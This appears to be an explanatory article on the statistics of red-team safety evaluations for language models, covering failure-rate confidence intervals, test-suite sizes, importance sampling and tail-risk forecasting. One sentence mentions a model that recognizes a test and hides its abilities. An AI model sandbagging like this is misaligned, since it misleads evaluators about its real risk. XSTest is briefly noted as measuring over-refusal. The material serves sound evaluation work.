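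When there are few failures, reading the outputs is simpler. People can check every flagged output, which removes false alarms to the extent that their judgments are correct, and then check a random sample of the rest for missed failures. Suppose they confirm 2 of the 3 flags and find nothing harmful in 100 of the 297 unflagged outputs. At the 95% level, up to 7 missed failures could remain among the 197 unread outputs, so the evaluation could contain from 2 to 9 real failures. This range reflects only uncertainty about the grading of these 300 outputs, which reading all of them would remove, and doesn't account for which attempts the testers happened to draw.

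## How much a few observed failures can establish

Suppose the 300 attempts in the running example are independent, and people have read every output and confirmed 3 failures. Whether 3 failures are enough depends on what the testers need to decide.

| Question | Answer from 3 failures in 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| Does the model ever produce harmful output under these attacks? | Yes |
| How high could the failure rate be? | Up to 2.56%, with one-sided 95% confidence |
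| Is the rate below a required threshold? | Yes for 3%, unclear for 1% |
| What is the rate? | Between 0.21% and 2.89%, with two-sided 95% confidence |

One failure would have been enough for the first answer, but a close estimate of the rate takes far more than three.

### Interval width and the number of failures

When failures are rare, the ratio of the exact interval's upper limit to its lower limit depends only on how many failures the testers saw, because the number of attempts cancels. The table also gives the relative margin of error, which is half the interval's width divided by the observed rate.

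| Observed failures | Upper limit ÷ lower limit | Relative margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 30 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Three failures in 30,000 attempts show a much lower failure rate than three in 300, but in both cases the upper end of the interval is 14 times the lower end. Reducing that ratio to two takes 35 failures, or about 3,500 attempts at a 1% failure rate.

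When attempts are independent and share one failure rate, the number of failures contains all the information in the grades about that rate, so no weighting scheme can extract more. If three of 300 attempts fail, the failures are equally likely to fall on any three attempts, whether the true rate is 0.5% or 2%. Random weights add no information about the model because they come from a random number generator.

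McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue for judging precision relative to the rate being estimated. A margin of 4 percentage points may be fine for a rate of 40%, but it is too wide to be useful for a rate of 0.1%. They suggest aiming for a relative margin of 0.5 or less and treating anything above 1 as unacceptable. Three failures in 300 attempts give a relative margin of about 1.3, which exceeds that limit. To meet the 0.5 target, the exact interval needed about 1,800 attempts (18 expected failures) at a true rate of 1%, and about 17 million attempts at a true rate of one in a million.

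When samples are large enough to meet that target, the four intervals McGrath and Burke compared, including the normal approximation and the exact interval, perform similarly. The choice of method therefore matters most when there are too few failures for any of them to give a close estimate. McGrath and Burke prefer the Wilson interval partly because they count coverage above 96% as a fault in a 95% interval, but the extra coverage matters little to someone who mainly wants a safe upper limit.

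### Attempts needed to get below a threshold

Many release decisions require only that the upper limit be below an agreed rate. The next table shows how many attempts are needed for a one-sided 95% exact limit below 1% or 0.1%. The last two columns give the chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5% or 0.2% meets the 1% requirement.

| Failures allowed | Attempts for a limit below 1% | Attempts for a limit below 0.1% | Chance of passing at 0.5% | Chance of passing at 0.2% |
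|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 | 32% | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 | 39% | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 | 46% | 93% |

The 299-attempt test is the smallest, but it rejects many acceptable models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the 1% threshold, would fail it 45% of the time. Allowing three failures in 773 attempts reduces this to 7%, and a model at exactly 1% still passes at most 5% of the time. These figures apply only if testers choose the number of attempts and allowed failures beforehand.

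In the running example, 3 failures in 300 attempts are too many to show that the failure rate is below 1%. If the testers had planned for 773 attempts from the start, they could still show this, but only if the remaining 473 attempts produced no failures. At a true failure rate of 0.5%, the chance of that is 9%.

### When no failures are stronger evidence than one

Instead of computing an interval, testers can ask how much a result favors one possible failure rate over another. The likelihood ratio answers this by dividing the probability of the result under one rate by its probability under the other. For a higher rate h and a lower rate l, x failures in n attempts give

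(h/l)^x × ((1 − h)/(1 − l))^(n − x).

Three failures in 300 attempts are 1.8 times as probable if the failure rate is 1% as if it is 0.5%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give 1% a probability of 64%. Zero failures would be 4.5 times as probable at the lower rate as at the higher one.

Kaur uses this ratio to compare an evaluation with no failures with one that has a single failure. The table shows the results for 520 attempts, comparing each rate with half that rate.

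| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Favors the lower rate 13.7 times | Favors the lower rate 6.8 times |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | Favors the lower rate 3.7 times | Favors the lower rate 1.8 times |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Favors the lower rate 1.3 times | Favors the higher rate 1.5 times |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | Favors the lower rate 1.03 times | Favors the higher rate 1.9 times |

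Finding no failures is stronger evidence than finding a single failure when the higher rate is above 0.13%, and weaker evidence when it is below. This threshold is roughly 0.69 divided by the number of attempts, so it would be 0.23% for 300 attempts.

Kaur describes the result at 1% as a clean evaluation outweighing a single failure. This is easy to misread, because one failure in 520 attempts also favors the lower rate. A model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. The two results favor different rates only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%. This comparison concerns how often the model fails, not whether it can produce the harmful output at all. A confirmed failure proves that it can, while a clean evaluation provides almost no evidence that it can't.

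The number of attempts a clean evaluation needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator judges that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts by treating a higher and a lower failure rate as equally likely. Kaur shows that the evidence should then favor the lower rate by at least 100 to 1. This requires 915 attempts without a failure to distinguish 1% from 0.5%, 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

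These numbers depend on the choice to compare each rate with half that rate. It takes 458 clean attempts to favor 0.5% over 1% by a factor of 10, but only 255 to favor 0.1% over 1% by as much. Testers should therefore report which rates they compared.

### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight public test suites with 250 to 2,100 items. A model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 items without a failure, and seven of the suites have at least that many. Meeting the same 5% threshold for a 0.1% failure rate would require 2,995 items, more than any of the suites has. A model with that failure rate would get through the 313 requests in StrongREJECT without a failure 73% of the time.

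The audit uses only each suite's size and doesn't assess its quality, and Kaur assumes the same failure rates for all of the suites. The calculations also treat items as independent, which overstates the evidence from suites built from a few templates. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that measure whether a model refuses too often. The general conclusion that these suites are large enough for rates near 1% and too small for rates near 0.01% is more reliable than any individual percentage.

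An attack procedure that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones can provide evidence much faster than a longer list of prompts. In Kaur's example, an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign would then favor the hypothesis that the model is acceptable by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would when the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the factor would be only 1.5. These percentages are invented, and measuring real ones would require models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. A model that recognizes the test and hides its abilities would also make the evidence look stronger than it is.

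### Small rates at deployment scale

A failure rate too low to show up in an evaluation can still cause frequent failures in use. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 attempts would produce ten failures on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harmful output, which would average one harmful output a day. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million attempts without a failure.

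Different queries usually have different probabilities of harmful output. If query i has probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The probability of at least one harmful output across many queries can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 10,000 queries at a probability of 0.01% each, it is 63%. Calculating it requires the probability for each query, which a single pass-or-fail grade cannot provide.

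### More samples per prompt

Testers can estimate these probabilities by sending the same prompt many times. Angell and colleagues sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without any jailbreak, to five small and medium-sized open models and generated 10,000 responses to each. They compared these responses with a single response in which the model always chose its most probable next token (a word or part of a word).

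| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts toward the higher percentages if even one of its 10,000 responses is harmful, so these percentages don't mean that a typical response is likely to be harmful. They are also very sensitive to grading errors. A grader that wrongly flags an average of one in 10,000 harmless responses would flag at least one response to 63% of safe requests.

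Repeated sampling measures the risk of these 313 requests more precisely, but it doesn't add new requests. Angell and colleagues also had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the estimated probability of harmful output often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% for the riskiest paraphrase. Ten thousand responses to one wording can therefore leave the risk of another wording of the same request very uncertain.

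### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of responses needed to estimate the rate of a rare event. Testers sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful output more often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of responses.

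Suppose harmful output has a probability of 0.01% under the original model and 20% under the altered one. In 500 responses, the original model would produce 0.05 harmful ones on average and the altered model 100. If each of those 100 has a weight of 1/2,000, the estimate is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or 0.01%.

These weights add information, unlike random weights, because they come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own outputs. Computing them usually requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers who can only send prompts and read responses cannot use the method.

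Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities around 0.01% from 500 responses. They checked estimates from 1,000 altered-model responses against 10,000 ordinary ones. This check is weak for the rarest cases. A reference estimate of 0.01% comes from a single harmful response in 10,000, so its exact interval has the 220-fold range in the table above. They left out requests with no harmful responses among the 10,000, and the check cannot confirm the much smaller probabilities they estimated, some below one in a billion.

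In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested much rarer events for which they could calculate reliable reference probabilities. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they could average the target token's probability over ordinary outputs without waiting for it to appear. Their method trains an altered model for each event, and they tested it on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

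One accuracy standard requires 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. Ordinary sampling meets this standard when the expected number of occurrences is about three, because the main risk is seeing none, and the chance of that is then about 5%. By the same reasoning, a red-team evaluation with three expected failures will usually estimate the failure rate to within a factor of ten.

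For token events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, Yang and colleagues' method needed on average over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling on the smaller model, including training. The advantage disappears for more common events. For a three-word sequence with a probability of 0.26%, the method needed about 60 times more computing than ordinary sampling. For similar sequences, it needed less only when the probability fell to around 3 in 100,000. Testers dealing with a 1% failure rate would do better to make more attempts.

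Harmful output is also harder to target than a chosen word. Yang and colleagues could directly raise the probability of their chosen word during training, but testers looking for harm would need a substitute signal that covers all the important ways a response can be harmful.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) instead rewrite the end of a text repeatedly, tending to keep changes that move it toward the rare behavior. They used this method on a small model trained on children's stories to look for text that was unusually hard to read or had an unusually high or low probability, and they used the bootstrap to put intervals around their estimates. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own token events, it worked for moderately rare ones but found no occurrences of those with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

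### Harm that the altered model misses

Importance sampling can seriously underestimate risk if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of harm that the original model can. Suppose half of the original model's harmful output is a kind the altered model almost never generates. Most estimates will then be about half the true probability, and neither the samples nor a bootstrap of them will reveal the problem.

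The Gaffke interval can account for unseen harm, but only if the importance weights have a known maximum. Testers can cap the weights at 2 by choosing the original or altered model at random for each response, with equal probability, and computing the weights for this mixture. But after 500 responses, the one-sided upper limit would be at least 1.2%, twice the 0.6% limit from 500 responses by the original model with no failures. Importance sampling can therefore make the estimate much better without lowering the guaranteed upper limit.

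Nazeri and colleagues obtain a guaranteed lower limit by searching for harmful responses and adding up their probabilities under the original model. Any they miss can only make the true probability higher. In one test with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the exact interval ran from 0% to 5.2%, and their method raised the lower limit to 0.00004%. A limit above zero proves that the model can produce output the grader counts as harmful. But the upper limit is still more than 100,000 times the lower one, and their search does not reduce it.

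### Extrapolating to more queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how risky the worst query in a large deployment will be from the riskiest queries in a small evaluation. The procedure is:

1. Estimate the probability of harmful output for every query in the evaluation.
2. Keep the ten highest probabilities.
3. Take minus the natural logarithm of each, and fit a power law to how this value falls as queries become rarer.
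4. Extend the fitted curve to the number of queries expected in deployment.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries each have at least a 0.0001% probability of producing a harmful output, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 0.01% probability. The negative natural logarithm of this minimum probability falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the riskiest 1 in 100,000 will have a probability of at least 1.7%. The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the figure for 1 in 1,000 were 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast would drop to 0.27%.

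Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all their settings for this task. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

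These forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same population as the evaluation queries, and that the evaluation is large enough to show how the highest probabilities behave. Attackers who adapt to the model would break the first assumption. The tests covered deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, far short of billions of queries. The forecasts also lack confidence intervals, so they cannot give a developer an upper limit with a stated coverage.
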